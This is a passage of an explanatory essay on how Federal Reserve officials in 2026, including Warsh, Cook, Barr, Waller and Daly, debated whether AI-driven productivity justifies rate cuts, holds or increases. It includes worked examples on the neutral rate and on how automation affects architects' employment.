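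The 1990s are a weaker precedent for cutting rates. Musalem pointed out that the FOMC held the policy rate above 5 percent then while core inflation came down, which kept the real rate above 3 percent. In February 2026 the real rate was below 1 percent. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, told reporters that the debate in the 1990s was about whether the Fed could put off raising rates, and that nobody was using productivity to argue for cuts. Yung quotes him as saying, "It's a cousin to the '90s but it really isn't the same situation."

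The FOMC did cut rates during the decade, but for other reasons. It made three quarter-point cuts between July 1995 and January 1996, after growth had slowed and inflation pressures had eased. It made three more in late 1998 in response to a financial crisis that had spread from Asia to Russia and Brazil and led to the collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, a large American hedge fund. Within a year the committee was raising rates again, and its target rate had reached 6.5 percent by May 2000. Musalem attributed those increases to an overheating economy and rising inflation.

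However, comparing real rates across three decades exaggerates the difference. Yung reports that a model co-developed by John Williams, now president of the New York Fed, put the neutral rate above 3.5 percent in 2000 and much lower in the past two decades. A real rate of 3 percent may therefore have restrained the economy less in 1998 than it would today. Even with this adjustment, Greenspan appears to have kept rates somewhere near neutral and let the economy grow, while Trump was asking for looser policy.

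Musalem said Greenspan also had help from smaller federal deficits, lower military spending after the Cold War, freer movement of goods, money and people, and an Asian recession that pushed down commodity prices. He said these forces were now absent or working in the opposite direction. In *Productivity growth and the challenge of real-time policymaking*, Williams also said the productivity boom contributed to low inflation, but that the many other influences made its effect hard to isolate.

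Musalem said the Fed made the opposite mistake during the Great Inflation, when it overestimated productivity growth and blamed rising prices on oil and other forces outside its control. Ending that inflation took a severe recession. Yung gives another warning from the early 2000s, when productivity was high and inflation low, the Fed kept rates low, and house prices and borrowing soared. Economists still dispute how much of the housing boom to blame on the Fed.

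Greenspan's decision to hold off raising rates in the 1990s worked because of conditions that were missing in February 2026. Core inflation was already falling when he chose to wait, while Cook had just described progress on inflation as stalled. The 1990s experience is a reason not to raise rates merely because growth is strong, but it gives much less support for cutting them while inflation is well above target.

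### Warsh as chair

Warsh took office in May 2026. The FOMC held rates steady at his first meeting in June, and in July he still described AI as a "paradigm shift" that would probably make the United States a big winner. By August 28, when he spoke at the Kansas City Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, he had stopped arguing for cuts.

In the AI part of his speech *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) mostly asked questions. He asked whether AI would cause a large and lasting rise in productivity, and when; whether it would help workers or compete with them; and whether the gains would go to AI companies and chipmakers or to other businesses and consumers. He still thought the potential for much higher growth was increasing. But he also said that policymakers observe only economic activity and "can only infer" what is happening to supply, whereas his earlier argument for rate cuts depended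 on a fairly confident estimate of supply.

He was much less tentative about current policy. PCE prices had risen 3.7 percent over twelve months, and at an annual rate of 4.1 percent over the last six. Prices for more than half of the goods and services in the index had risen by over 3 percent in a year, compared with about a third in the two decades before the pandemic. Unemployment was 4.1 percent, which he considered consistent with full employment. "So the Fed's predominant focus right now should be on prices," he said. He also attributed more than half of that year's growth in business investment to AI, so AI was adding to spending well before anyone could measure its effect on supply.

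Mueller (2026) reported in *Warsh's hawkish turn meets its skeptics* that the speech cast doubt on Trump's argument that cooling prices justified lower rates. The FOMC raised rates the next month. In *My Warsh decoder ring*, the economist Ethan Harris thought that Warsh had dropped the explicit case for cuts but kept the logic behind it. That seems right. A person can consistently believe that AI will eventually lower inflation and still want higher rates when inflation is 3.7 percent.

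Warsh was more cautious again on November 16, at a Fed conference on productivity and jobs in San Francisco. He said productivity growth had been fairly strong, but "it hasn't yet broken out definitively and structurally to the upside" (Inquisitr, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses*, 2026). Throughout the speech he called AI "super intelligence", or SI, the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use.

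He described three scenarios that Fed staff had begun to model, and stressed that they were not forecasts:

- AI raises productivity, workers and owners of capital share the gains, and the economy grows faster than its long-run average while staying close to full employment.
- Growth is still above average, but AI displaces some workers, and unemployment rises above levels consistent with full employment.
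- Returns on AI investment disappoint, share prices fall and the economy slows. It later recovers, but without the productivity gains.

Only the first resembles the boom Warsh had described as a nominee. In *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, Rugaber (2026) observed that Warsh spent more time than before on the risks of AI but did not mention inflation, although many of his colleagues blamed data-center construction for rising prices and were ready to raise rates again in December.

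### The Fed's AI task force

The conference was part of the work of a task force on productivity and jobs, one of five that Warsh announced after his first FOMC meeting. The Federal Reserve (2026) named the task force's leaders in July: Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; Asha Sharma, who runs Microsoft's Xbox business; and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at the AI company Anthropic. They are to assess the economic effects of AI and other general-purpose technologies and report to the FOMC.

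The task force can only advise. Warsh told Congress that the Fed was "not outsourcing anything", as FedScoop reported, and said at Jackson Hole that the five groups' recommendations would have "no bearing" on current decisions.

All three leaders work for or invest in companies developing AI. Harris called them "true believers" who already agreed that AI would let the economy grow faster without inflation, and he saw no need for them to meet. The financial ties are a fair concern, but Andreessen's remarks in November did not fit Harris's description. Brown (2026) reports in *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* that Andreessen expected the size of AI's economic effects to disappoint both utopians and "doomers".

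Andreessen said that innovation quickly raises productivity and lowers prices in industries such as technology and media, but that regulation and weak competition hold back change in health care, education and housing. As a result, he said, AI would destroy fewer jobs than many people fear, but productivity "just simply may not grow very much."

If he is right, the case for rate cuts is weaker. Health care, education and housing are among families' largest expenses, so cheaper software would do little to lower their overall cost of living. Musalem had described a related problem. When one industry becomes more productive and its prices fall, workers and money often move into industries where productivity grows slowly, which limits the gain for the whole economy.

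Other speakers reported large gains. Max Levchin, head of the lending company Affirm, said AI had made its engineers five times as productive and cut the cost of new features by 80 percent. Erik Wexler, who runs the health system Providence, said tools that transcribe appointments saved some physicians two to four hours of paperwork a day. His example counts against Andreessen's claim that health care resists change. But these are executives' accounts of particular tasks in their own organizations. A doctor who finishes her notes earlier lowers the cost of care only if she sees more patients or her employer needs fewer doctors.

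Jones, the only academic economist among the three, attended but did not speak, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Warsh asked the panels who would benefit from AI and what it might do over the next six, 12 and 18 months. According to EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (2026), the task force had not settled how fast AI would spread, which workers it would affect most or how the Fed should adjust interest rates in response. Warsh had asked for recommendations by the end of the year but warned that some of the task forces might be late. This task force had published none by early December.

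### What a rise in unemployment would mean

Cook was in the audience in San Francisco, and Warsh's second scenario closely resembles the one she described in February. Her argument and the case for lower rates both start from a productivity boom, but they differ on what rising unemployment during the boom would mean.

The case for lower rates implies that the new unemployment is slack, meaning that stronger demand could put these people back to work. Cook had raised that possibility in May 2025, but her February argument implies that much of the unemployment is not slack. Warsh never directly applied his case for cuts to AI unemployment. As a nominee, he expected new jobs to appear, and he was describing an economy close to full employment.

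His November wording leaves the question open, and he did not say what the FOMC should do. Unemployment above the level consistent with full employment is slack, which would favor a cut. But he named labor-market frictions as one of the causes, and frictions such as slow retraining normally raise the natural rate of unemployment.

Inflation could help the committee judge why unemployment had risen. It should slow if spending had fallen behind capacity, but need not slow if workers lacked the right skills. The cause would be hard to infer from inflation during a data-center boom, though, because heavy demand for chips and electricity could keep inflation high even while weak spending kept many displaced workers unemployed.

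The 1990s boom does not resolve the disagreement, because unemployment fell during it. Greenspan had to judge how far unemployment could fall before inflation picked up, but he never had to decide whether to cut rates to help workers displaced by computers. Warsh had not faced such a decision by August 2026, when unemployment was slightly lower and inflation was higher than when Cook gave her warning.

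## The view that AI calls for steady or higher interest rates

Several Fed officials expected AI to raise productivity but did not see that as a reason to cut interest rates. Michael Barr, Alberto Musalem and Board Vice Chair Philip Jefferson argued this before Kevin Warsh chaired his first FOMC meeting in June 2026. Musalem noted that Jerome Powell, then chair, had taken questions on the subject at press conferences in January and March.

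The three officials had two main concerns. Companies were spending heavily on AI years before it could add much to economic output, and that spending could push up prices. And if AI did bring a long period of fast growth, the neutral rate of interest would probably rise, so a policy rate that had been about right would become too low.

### Barr's three scenarios

Barr gave his speech on February 17, a week before Cook spoke at the NABE conference. He built it around three scenarios that closely resemble the ones Warsh described in November.

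In Barr's scenario of gradual adoption, AI spreads like earlier general-purpose technologies, perhaps a little faster. Productivity grows about as fast as it did in the late 1990s and early 2000s, or faster. Some occupations disappear and new ones emerge, slowly enough that many workers can retrain or find other work. Unemployment might rise for a while because people lack the skills employers want, but real wages rise.

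Barr called his scenario of rapid adoption a "jobless boom". In it, AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal with little supervision, replace people in many professional and service occupations, while robots and self-driving vehicles take over factory and transport work. New companies built around AI drive older ones out of business. Layoffs rise sharply, and over time many people leave the labor force because employers have no use for them. Barr said society would have to rethink the safety net so that the gains did not all go to a small group of owners and "AI superstars".

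In the last scenario, progress stalls because AI companies run short of training data, electricity or money. Barr cited an estimate that AI investment will require $1 trillion of new debt over five years. If customers buy less AI than the companies expected, lenders could take large losses. He compared this risk with the railroad bankruptcies that weakened American banks before the Panic of 1893, and with the overbuilding of fiber-optic networks that hurt bond markets in the early 2000s.

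Barr thought the research so far fit gradual adoption best. In a Census Bureau survey, 17 percent of businesses reported using AI in December 2025, and about 30 percent of those with more than 250 employees did. Workers had adopted generative AI about as quickly as they adopted computers after the IBM PC came out, but the consulting firm McKinsey found that most companies using AI were still experimenting with it. He also cited research on manufacturers showing that a new technology often lowers productivity at first, while a company reorganizes, and raises it later.

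Barr did not discuss interest rates separately for each scenario, but his reasoning leads to a different answer for each. Under gradual adoption, wages and output can grow faster without adding to inflation, but the neutral rate rises too, so there is no clear case for lower rates. In a jobless boom, unemployment would stay high even with the economy near its potential. Barr said monetary policy can respond to a cyclical downturn but cannot change the structural forces that determine how many people have jobs in the long run. A rise in the natural rate of unemployment would call for policies that the Fed does not control.

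If AI stalled, falling investment and share prices would lower spending and cause ordinary cyclical unemployment, which rate cuts can reduce. Of Barr's three scenarios, this one therefore gives the clearest case for a cut, although he did not say how the Fed should respond.

Barr made the structural argument a week before Cook and more directly, but he qualified it. He said that some parts of the labor market might change structurally while others did not, and that policymakers would find it hard to tell the difference at the time. He expected the disruption to be painful but fairly short, with new jobs appearing over the long term. He wanted to hold rates steady until he saw goods inflation falling, and concluded that "the AI boom is unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy ...".

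### Why faster growth can raise the neutral rate

Barr and Jefferson explained the link between productivity and the neutral rate in the same way. If people expect their incomes to grow faster, they save less today. If new equipment earns a higher return, businesses want to borrow more to buy it. With less saving and more borrowing, the interest rate that balances the two goes up. In a February 6 speech, *Economic Outlook and Supply-Side (Dis)Inflation Dynamics*, Jefferson (2026) said a persistent rise in productivity growth would probably raise the neutral rate "at least temporarily". Barr had already raised his long-run estimate of the neutral rate modestly in 2025 because of higher productivity.

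Economists often write the saving half of this argument as a formula:

*r\** = time preference + *c* × expected growth

Time preference is the return people would want for putting off spending even if they expected their incomes to stay the same. Growth means growth in income per person. The coefficient *c* measures how strongly people prefer to spend similar amounts from year to year. Someone who expects to be richer next year would like to spend some of that money now, so she needs a higher interest rate to be willing to wait.

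Suppose time preference is 0.25 percent, *c* is 0.5 and people expect growth of 1.5 percent a year. The neutral rate is then 0.25 + 0.5 × 1.5, or 1 percent. If AI leads people to expect growth of 2.5 percent, the neutral rate rises to 1.5 percent. With a *c* of 1, the same change in expectations would raise it by one percentage point. Economists disagree about the value of *c*, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

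Whether the neutral rate rises also depends on how long the productivity gains continue. The table uses the same numbers to compare several cases.

| Productivity | Expected growth over the next year | Neutral rate (*r\**) |
|---|---|---|
| Grows at its usual pace | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Jumps by an extra 1%, and half of the gain fades within a year | 1.0% | 0.75% |
| Jumps by an extra 1% and keeps the gain, then grows as usual | 1.5% | 1.0% |
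| Grows 1 point faster for many years | 2.5% | 1.5% |

A productivity gain might fade if, for example, a company got more out of its staff for a few months by setting a pace they could not keep up. Musalem explained that a short-lived gain mainly lowers costs, so inflation slows and the central bank may be able to cut rates. If productivity keeps growing faster, people and companies spend more in anticipation, and that spending can outweigh the cost savings. The central bank then usually has to raise its rate to avoid higher inflation. A lasting but one-time gain leaves the neutral rate unchanged, though it may lower inflation for a while.

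This complicates Warsh's earlier case for cuts. He expected an exceptionally powerful wave of productivity growth, but the longer such a wave lasts, the more it raises the neutral rate. His conclusion can still hold if inflation falls. If inflation falls from 3 to 2 percent while the neutral rate rises from 1 to 1.5 percent, the policy rate implied by the balanced-approach rule, assuming no slack, still falls from 4.5 to 3.5 percent. If inflation instead stays at 3 percent, the implied rate rises to 5 percent.

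The effect on the neutral rate may be small. Barr cited an estimate that over the next decade AI could add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity, which measures output per combined unit of labor and capital. If growth in income per person rose by the same amount, the neutral rate in the example would rise by only 0.15 to 0.45 points. Barr also pointed out that AI might only replace the fading benefits of earlier inventions. Productivity growth would then stay near its usual rate and would not raise the neutral rate.

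It was also unclear in 2026 whether the recent productivity gains would last. Jefferson said business productivity had grown by 2.2 percent a year from the start of 2020 to the third quarter of 2025, compared with 1.5 percent over the previous business cycle. He thought some of the increase was a one-time result of companies using labor-saving technology when workers were scarce during the pandemic. Other causes, such as the large number of new high-tech companies, might last longer.

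Musalem thought the recovery in productivity since the pandemic was less likely to last long, because it came from automation and from companies giving each worker more equipment. In theory, he said, such gains would tend to lower inflation and might allow rate cuts. They do little to support the argument that AI had already raised the neutral rate. His stronger argument was that inflation was well above target and AI was adding to demand.

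### Spending that comes before the gains

Musalem compared the promise of AI to what economists call a "news shock", in which people act on something they expect to happen later. Investors who expect large profits from AI bid up the shares of technology companies. Shareholders feel richer and spend more. The companies order chips, hire builders and sign contracts for electricity. All of this raises spending now, before most of the extra output arrives.

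Jefferson had made much the same argument in February, saying that even if AI eventually made the economy much more productive, the immediate increase in demand could raise inflation temporarily unless monetary policy offset it. Barr gave the example of data centers needing more power than an inefficient grid could deliver. In late May, Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed also argued in Tokyo that markets were counting on AI investment to lower inflation when it might be adding to it, according to a summary by investingLive (2026).

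Musalem thought that if a central bank ignored this inflation and waited for AI to reduce it, people might stop expecting inflation to return to 2 percent. That could leave inflation higher both now and later, whether or not the productivity gains arrived.

Jefferson was less worried in February. He expected inflation to start falling again that year as the effect of tariffs faded, possibly helped by productivity. Because people still expected low inflation in the long run, he saw "more leeway for the supply side of the economy to evolve" without the Fed keeping rates high as a precaution. He supported holding the policy rate, which he judged roughly neutral after 1.75 percentage points of cuts since mid-2024.

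His inflation forecast soon looked too optimistic. PCE inflation rose from an estimated 2.9 percent in December to 3.8 percent in April, mainly because the conflict in Iran raised gasoline prices.

Jefferson returned to the subject in November, in *Speech by Vice Chair Jefferson on new technology, old questions* (2026) on the 13th and in a discussion on the 19th. According to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report of the discussion, he warned that AI investment was adding to both demand and inflation, which he had described in February as a possibility. He still considered the timing and scale of the productivity gains uncertain.

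### What could lower the neutral rate

In February, Cook said fuller productivity gains and greater income inequality could eventually lower the neutral rate, according to Newsquawk's summary, *Fed's Cook (voter) says neutral rate could fall over time*.

The effect of fuller productivity gains on interest rates depends mostly on timing. While companies are building data centers, they compete with other borrowers for funds. Once they have built most of what they need, they borrow less. People also have less reason to spend in anticipation of higher incomes once they have received them.

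Inequality raises saving because people with high incomes save a larger share of what they earn. If AI shifted $100 billion a year from workers who save 5 percent of their income to shareholders who save 40 percent, total saving would rise by $35 billion a year. The neutral rate would then fall unless somebody wanted to borrow the extra money at the current interest rate. Musalem described the same mechanism in a note to his speech, saying that AI could displace workers, reduce labor's share of national income and increase inequality, which would push down the neutral rate and the policy rate with it.

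This complicates Cook's warning about rate cuts. In the earlier example, where AI unemployment created no slack, the balanced-approach rule kept the policy rate at 4.5 percent. If the same job losses moved enough income to wealthy savers to lower the neutral rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, the rate under the rule would fall to 4 percent. A half-point cut would then only keep policy from becoming tighter. It would not be meant to bring back the lost jobs, and it need not add to inflation.

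AI could therefore raise the neutral rate at first, through an investment boom, and lower it later, through a large loss of labor income. Cook, Barr and Musalem did not estimate the size of either effect. In a jobless boom like the one Barr described, the downward effect could be substantial, and officials who had raised their estimates of the neutral rate during the investment boom might be slow to lower them.

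### Cook's turn toward inflation

After February, Cook continued to speak about AI and jobs but focused more on inflation. In a speech at Stanford on May 27, *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, Cook (2026) said that inflation was "clearly moving in the wrong direction". Energy was the main reason, but core inflation was also at 3.3 percent, its highest since 2023.

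She worried that AI would push up prices that tariffs and oil had already raised. Companies had announced more than $1.5 trillion of data-center plans and had carried out only a small part of them. AI was already raising the prices of chips, other high-tech equipment and software. Pay had risen notably in specialized construction trades, and electricity and water each cost about 5 percent more than a year earlier. If companies also invested in robots, demand would rise further.

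Unemployment was 4.3 percent, the same as in February and in line with estimates of the natural rate. Cook still thought AI could eliminate jobs before it created new ones, but said there was no conclusive evidence that this was happening. She also softened her February wording, saying only that "we could be approaching" the largest reorganization of work in generations. In a Fed survey she mentioned, the vast majority of small businesses said AI had not changed their labor costs.

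Cook favored holding rates and was prepared to raise them if inflation did not start to fall. She also said she was prepared to move toward lower rates if the labor market deteriorated, and she made no exception for job losses caused by AI. In February she had warned that rate cuts might not offset AI unemployment, but she had not ruled out cutting in response to it.

By July 15, Cook was less concerned about jobs. She told the Exchequer Club in Washington that the most dire predictions about AI and employment "have not come to fruition". She still saw a significant risk, but no greater than a year earlier. Unemployment had fallen to 4.2 percent, and job openings had picked up in the previous few months. Many first-time job seekers were still struggling, and she listed several possible reasons for low hiring, including long-term structural change, excessive hiring after the pandemic and remote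 work. In February, she had linked recent graduates' difficulties to AI.

She compared the Fed's two goals to a seesaw that had tilted slightly toward the risk of job losses in mid-2025 and now tilted clearly toward inflation. She blamed two price shocks that forecasters had not expected a year earlier: the conflict in the Middle East and the AI building boom. Prices of goods other than food and energy had risen at an annual rate of 5 percent so far that year, though they had tended to fall before the pandemic. Schwab's *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* reports that consumer prices for computer software and accessories rose a record 17 percent in the year to June.

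Some evidence pointed the other way. Most measures showed wage growth slowing to a pace Cook considered consistent with 2 percent inflation, and people still expected inflation to come down in the long run. She voted to hold the policy rate in June and at the end of July. *Fed's Cook ready to hike rates 'if necessary'* (Campbell, 2026) reports that she wanted to give recent economic trends more time to play out.

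### Chips, electricians and general inflation

The AI boom raised another problem for the Fed, because higher interest rates reduce spending throughout the economy but do not produce more chips or power lines. On September 28, Cook tried to distinguish the price increases the Fed should respond to from those it should leave alone.

Cook said some of the rise in prices for chips, computers and software reflected a shift in spending toward AI and should ease as suppliers caught up. "Attempting to fight sector-specific inflation with monetary policy could be a mistake," she said, as quoted in *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term* (Irwin, 2026). She was more concerned about data centers driving up the cost of construction, labor and energy, which the rest of the economy also uses.

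Suppose laptops become 10 percent more expensive because AI companies are buying so many memory chips. A family that needs a laptop then has less to spend on other things. The price index goes up, but the increase stops once chipmakers have expanded. Now suppose a data center hires electricians away from local builders by offering higher pay. The builders have to match the offer, so new houses and shop repairs cost more. If other workers then ask for raises to keep up with the cost of living, inflation can continue after the data center is finished.

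The distinction makes sense but is hard to apply. One AI project can raise both chip prices and electricians' rates, and higher chip prices eventually make cars and appliances more expensive. In both cases, the Fed sees prices rising in several industries and has to guess whether the increases will continue.

Cook expected productivity to bring "modest disinflation within the next few years", but not soon enough to offset the pressure on prices later in 2026. She also said there was limited evidence that AI was causing widespread disruption in the labor market.

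Three days later, she told John Williams of the New York Fed that inflation from the AI boom was "one of the main things that concerns me right now for 2027". Saphir (2026), in *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk*, also reports how she explained her change in thinking. Central banks used to ignore most supply shocks, because a higher policy rate cannot lower the world oil price or end a war, but can put people out of work. Cook thought that the best response might sometimes be different now that such shocks came more often and had surprisingly lasting effects, depending partly on which industries they affected.

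In both Cook's February and autumn arguments, the Fed could change total spending but could not remove the underlying cause of the problem, whether that was a lack of suitable skills or a shortage of electricians. In February, she concluded that rate cuts might not be the right remedy for unemployment. In the autumn, she supported rate increases even though they were an imperfect remedy for inflation. Both conclusions favor tighter policy, and a critic could fairly ask why the limits of interest rates are a reason to avoid cuts but not increases. Cook's concern about inflation expectations is a reasonable answer. Schools and training programs can help displaced workers, but if the public comes to expect high inflation, bringing it back down is mainly the Fed's job.

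### The September increase and Cook's dissent

The FOMC voted unanimously on September 16 to raise the policy rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to a range of 3.75 to 4 percent. It was the first increase since 2023 and the first rate change of 2026. PCE inflation was 3.4 percent in August, down from 3.7 percent in June, and had been above the 2 percent target for more than five and a half years. Trump, who still wanted cuts, criticized the decision but mostly blamed the committee rather than Warsh.

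On October 28, the committee voted 10–2 to leave the rate unchanged. Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, wanted another quarter-point increase. It was Cook's first dissent since she joined the Board in 2022. Gioino (2026) writes in *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms* that her dissent was a surprise, because forecasters had named Hammack and two other regional bank presidents as the most likely dissenters.

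The majority wanted more information before moving again. Warsh said that credit had become tighter for some businesses and households since September, as the committee had intended, and that investors were "becoming somewhat more discerning" about where they put their money (Xinhua, *U.S. Fed holds interest rate steady ahead of midterm elections*, 2026). Consumer prices had risen by 3.7 percent in the year to September, but by only 2.6 percent excluding food and energy.

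Cook explained her vote on November 20 at the Central Bank of Chile's annual conference. The Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报 (Securities Times) reports in *美联储加息，又传新消息* (2026) that she saw no clear sign of inflation falling and thought it too risky for the Fed to be patient. Energy alone did not explain inflation, because price increases had spread to airfares, appliances, furniture, hotels and restaurants. Announced data-center plans had passed $2 trillion, up from $1.5 trillion in July, and companies had carried out only a small part of them. She considered interest rates too low to restrain this investment, and rising share prices continued to support consumer spending. If the Fed waited too long, it might need larger increases later, which could strain the financial system and hurt households.

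Real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates support her view. The real rate was about 0.7 percent when she gave her warning in February. By April, inflation of 3.8 percent had pushed it slightly below zero, although the FOMC had not cut rates. After the September increase, the policy rate was about 3.9 percent. *Federal Reserve keeps rates unchanged despite elevated inflation* (Rugaber, 2026) gives a forecast of 3.6 percent for September PCE inflation, which would leave the real rate at about 0.3 percent, still lower than in February. This comparison overstates the loosening if businesses and families expected gasoline prices to fall again, since their decisions depend on the inflation they expect. But even using core inflation, which was forecast at 3.1 percent, the balanced-approach rule gives a policy rate of almost 4.7 percent, higher than the actual rate, assuming a neutral real rate of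 1 percent and no slack.

In her latest account of AI and jobs, also given in the Chile speech, Cook said that history made permanent mass unemployment unlikely, but that old jobs could disappear before new ones arrived. She said employers wanted fewer coders and simultaneous interpreters, young people were taking longer to find work, and entry-level jobs were coming under pressure first. In her account, AI had not yet noticeably affected the overall unemployment rate, which Rugaber put at 4.2 percent in late October.

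She still held the concern behind her February warning, but the FOMC had not faced the choice it described, between helping workers displaced by AI and controlling inflation, because total unemployment had hardly changed. Economic evidence instead supported a different part of her argument, that the downsides of the AI boom could come before its benefits.

The policy rate was likely to rise again in December. Inflation accelerated in October, and Rugaber reported that many FOMC members had signaled support for further increases. According to *美联储理事库克为10月异见投票辩护* (杨, 2026), Christopher Waller, who had voted for a cut in January, gave arguments for a half-point increase. Investors considered an increase almost certain but expected quarter-point increases in both December and January. Cook did not say what she wanted the committee to do in December.

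Higher rates might restrain the rest of the economy more than they restrain AI. A quarter-point increase in loan rates is more likely to change the plans of a family looking for a house than those of a company that expects enormous profits from AI. The average 30-year mortgage rate reached 7.4 percent in October, and the consulting firm Oxford Economics estimated that higher mortgage rates had made buying a home unaffordable for 5 million more Americans since the start of the year.

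Market forces had raised mortgage rates before the September decision, so the Fed was not solely responsible. But if the FOMC has to offset AI spending by reducing other spending, much of the burden will fall on homebuilders, car dealers and their employees. Some of those employees could lose their jobs during an AI boom even though AI had not taken over any of their work. Their unemployment would be cyclical, and lower interest rates could help them find work again.

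## The view that AI will not cause mass unemployment

Christopher Waller, one of the two governors who voted for a rate cut in January 2026, agreed with Cook that AI would eliminate jobs before it created new ones, but he expected the new jobs to come, as they had after earlier inventions. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, thought the most extreme predictions about AI were unlikely to come true.

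### Waller's case

In *Innovation at the Speed of AI*, a speech at a financial technology conference in October 2025, Waller (2025) disputed Karl Marx's theory that machines would replace workers until unemployment brought on a revolution. He said the theory overlooked that "capital and labor are complements, not substitutes". Capital here means machines, buildings and software. It is a substitute for labor if having more of it leads employers to want fewer workers, and a complement if it makes workers more useful to them. For example, a dishwasher is a substitute for the person who washes the plates, while a second oven is a complement because it gives a restaurant a reason to hire another cook.

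Waller's evidence was that the US capital stock, adjusted for inflation, is seven times larger than in 1950, yet unemployment was 4.4 percent in September 1950 and 4.3 percent in August 2025. This is good evidence that having more machines does not by itself create lasting unemployment. It is weaker evidence about any one trade, and the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.

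He also thought forecasters tend to be too gloomy because they can see which jobs a technology threatens but not the ones it will create. When cars arrived, the threat to saddlemakers was obvious, but few people guessed that the same skills could be used to make car seats, or that car factories would employ many more people at higher pay.

Waller expected the change to cause some hardship. He cited research by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who found that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen about 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. Retailers told him they were shrinking their call centers and computing departments, mostly by not replacing people who left, and several said they might lay people off in 2026. He said new jobs could take a couple more years to replace the old ones, according to investingLive's *Fed's Waller*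 (2025).

He concluded that policymakers "must let the disruption occur" and trust that the benefits would exceed the costs in the long run. He was mainly arguing against regulating AI too early, which he thought was Europe's usual mistake with new technology. He still wanted workers and companies to get help adjusting.

On February 24, 2026, the day of Cook's warning, Waller told a Boston Fed conference by video that he was "not a doom and gloomer", according to Reuters reporter Michael Derby. He called AI "a tool we can use" and did not think it would do everything and leave people "working the drive-through window at McDonald's", though he accepted that workers might find it unsettling. He was optimistic even though, as he said in his prepared text, *Operationalizing AI at the Federal Reserve* (Waller 2026), he had never seen a technological revolution like it.

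He was more worried about the immediate future. A day earlier, at the NABE conference, he had said that AI was one reason hiring might remain weak, according to headlines collected by Metals Mine (2026). Companies were still working out whether AI would let them employ fewer people or move staff to other work.

By November Waller had reversed his position on interest rates. EconoTimes' *Fed's Waller Urges Further Rate Hikes With PCE Inflation at 3.6%* (2026) reports that he called for more increases because inflation was too high, even though hiring was still subdued. Unemployment was 4.1 percent, and he described the job market as "low hire, low fire". The report does not suggest that he had also changed his mind about AI and jobs.

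### Daly's comparison with electricity

Daly argued mainly that "transformations take time" in *The AI Moment?* (2026), a San Francisco Fed letter published the day before Cook's speech. Scientists first generated electric current in the 1830s, but electricity took nearly a century to raise productivity across the economy. Engineers had to invent the light bulb and the electric motor, and builders had to lay out a grid. Then companies had to redesign their factories and retrain their workers.

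Daly thought many companies were using AI the way a factory might replace its steam engine with an electric motor and change nothing else. Lenders, for example, were using it to review documents and check finished loan applications. That saved time and money but did not change how lending worked. She wasn't sure that the current kind of AI would ever lead businesses to reorganize on the scale that electricity had.

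She asked whether AI would need as long as electricity and answered, "Maybe, but we are already well into it." By her account, AI research began in the 1940s and 1950s, so the technology was already about 70 years old when ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

The letter is about productivity and says very little about job losses. It supports the optimistic view indirectly, because workers have more time to retrain if companies must redesign their operations before they can cut many jobs. The comparison with electricity may overstate how much time workers have, because factories needed new wiring and often new buildings to make full use of electricity, while offices can start using AI on the computers they already have.

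In June, Daly too called AI a tool and told Bloomberg Television that the outcome would depend on what people chose to do with it. In the transcript, *Fed's Daly on the Economic Impact of AI, Labor Markets, Monetary Policy* (2026), she describes a machine-tool company that used to work from other people's designs and could now produce its own. Its chief executive had expected AI to cut costs and was now thinking about new revenue. Cutting costs alone reduces the number of workers a company needs, but a new line of business may increase it. Daly also said that tariffs and oil, rather than AI investment, were driving inflation. Cook had warned about a week earlier that AI was already raising some prices.

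By November, Daly saw "a technology-driven growth boom" but still no productivity gain as large as electricity's. In *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR's Policy Forum*, Daly (2026) told a Stanford audience that everyone expected AI to be transformative and disruptive, but nobody knew exactly when.

### How automation can create work

Suppose an architect spends half her time drawing house plans and the other half meeting clients, visiting sites and dealing with building inspectors. If AI takes over the drawing, she can serve twice as many clients. AI then substitutes for her drawing and complements the rest of her work, which becomes more valuable to her employer.

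As in Cook's programming example, employment then depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage rise in the quantity sold for each 1 percent fall in price.

Say that 1,000 architects each complete 10 plans a year and sell them for $8,000 apiece. Each architect brings in $80,000, and for simplicity all of it is her pay. AI then doubles her output to 20 plans a year at no extra cost. If her pay stays the same and competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, the price falls to $4,000. With an elasticity of *e*, the number of architects needed is:

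architects = 1,000 × 2^(*e* − 1)

| Elasticity (*e*) | Plans sold at $4,000 | Architects needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 0.5 | about 14,100 | about 710 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | about 28,300 | about 1,410 |

Employment falls if the elasticity of demand is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Demand is more likely to respond strongly when many people want something they can't yet afford. That response weakens once most of them have it, so an occupation that gained jobs from one improvement can lose them from the next.

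The example overstates how many architects firms would need, because architects' time usually accounts for only part of the price. If half of the $8,000 pays for other things, doubling architects' output lowers the price only to $6,000. With an elasticity of 1.5, firms then sell about 15,400 plans and need only 770 architects. The elasticity would have to be about 2.4 to keep all 1,000 in work. If firms leave the price at $8,000 and keep the savings as profit, they need 500.

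Job losses among architects don't necessarily reduce total employment. In the first row of the table, 500 architects lose their jobs, but customers save $4,000 on each of 10,000 plans, or $40 million a year. If customers spend that money at restaurants, garages and clinics that also take in $80,000 per worker, it supports 500 jobs. It supports fewer if they spend it on things that take little labor to produce, such as video streaming. The architects who lost their jobs may also be unable or unwilling to do the new work.

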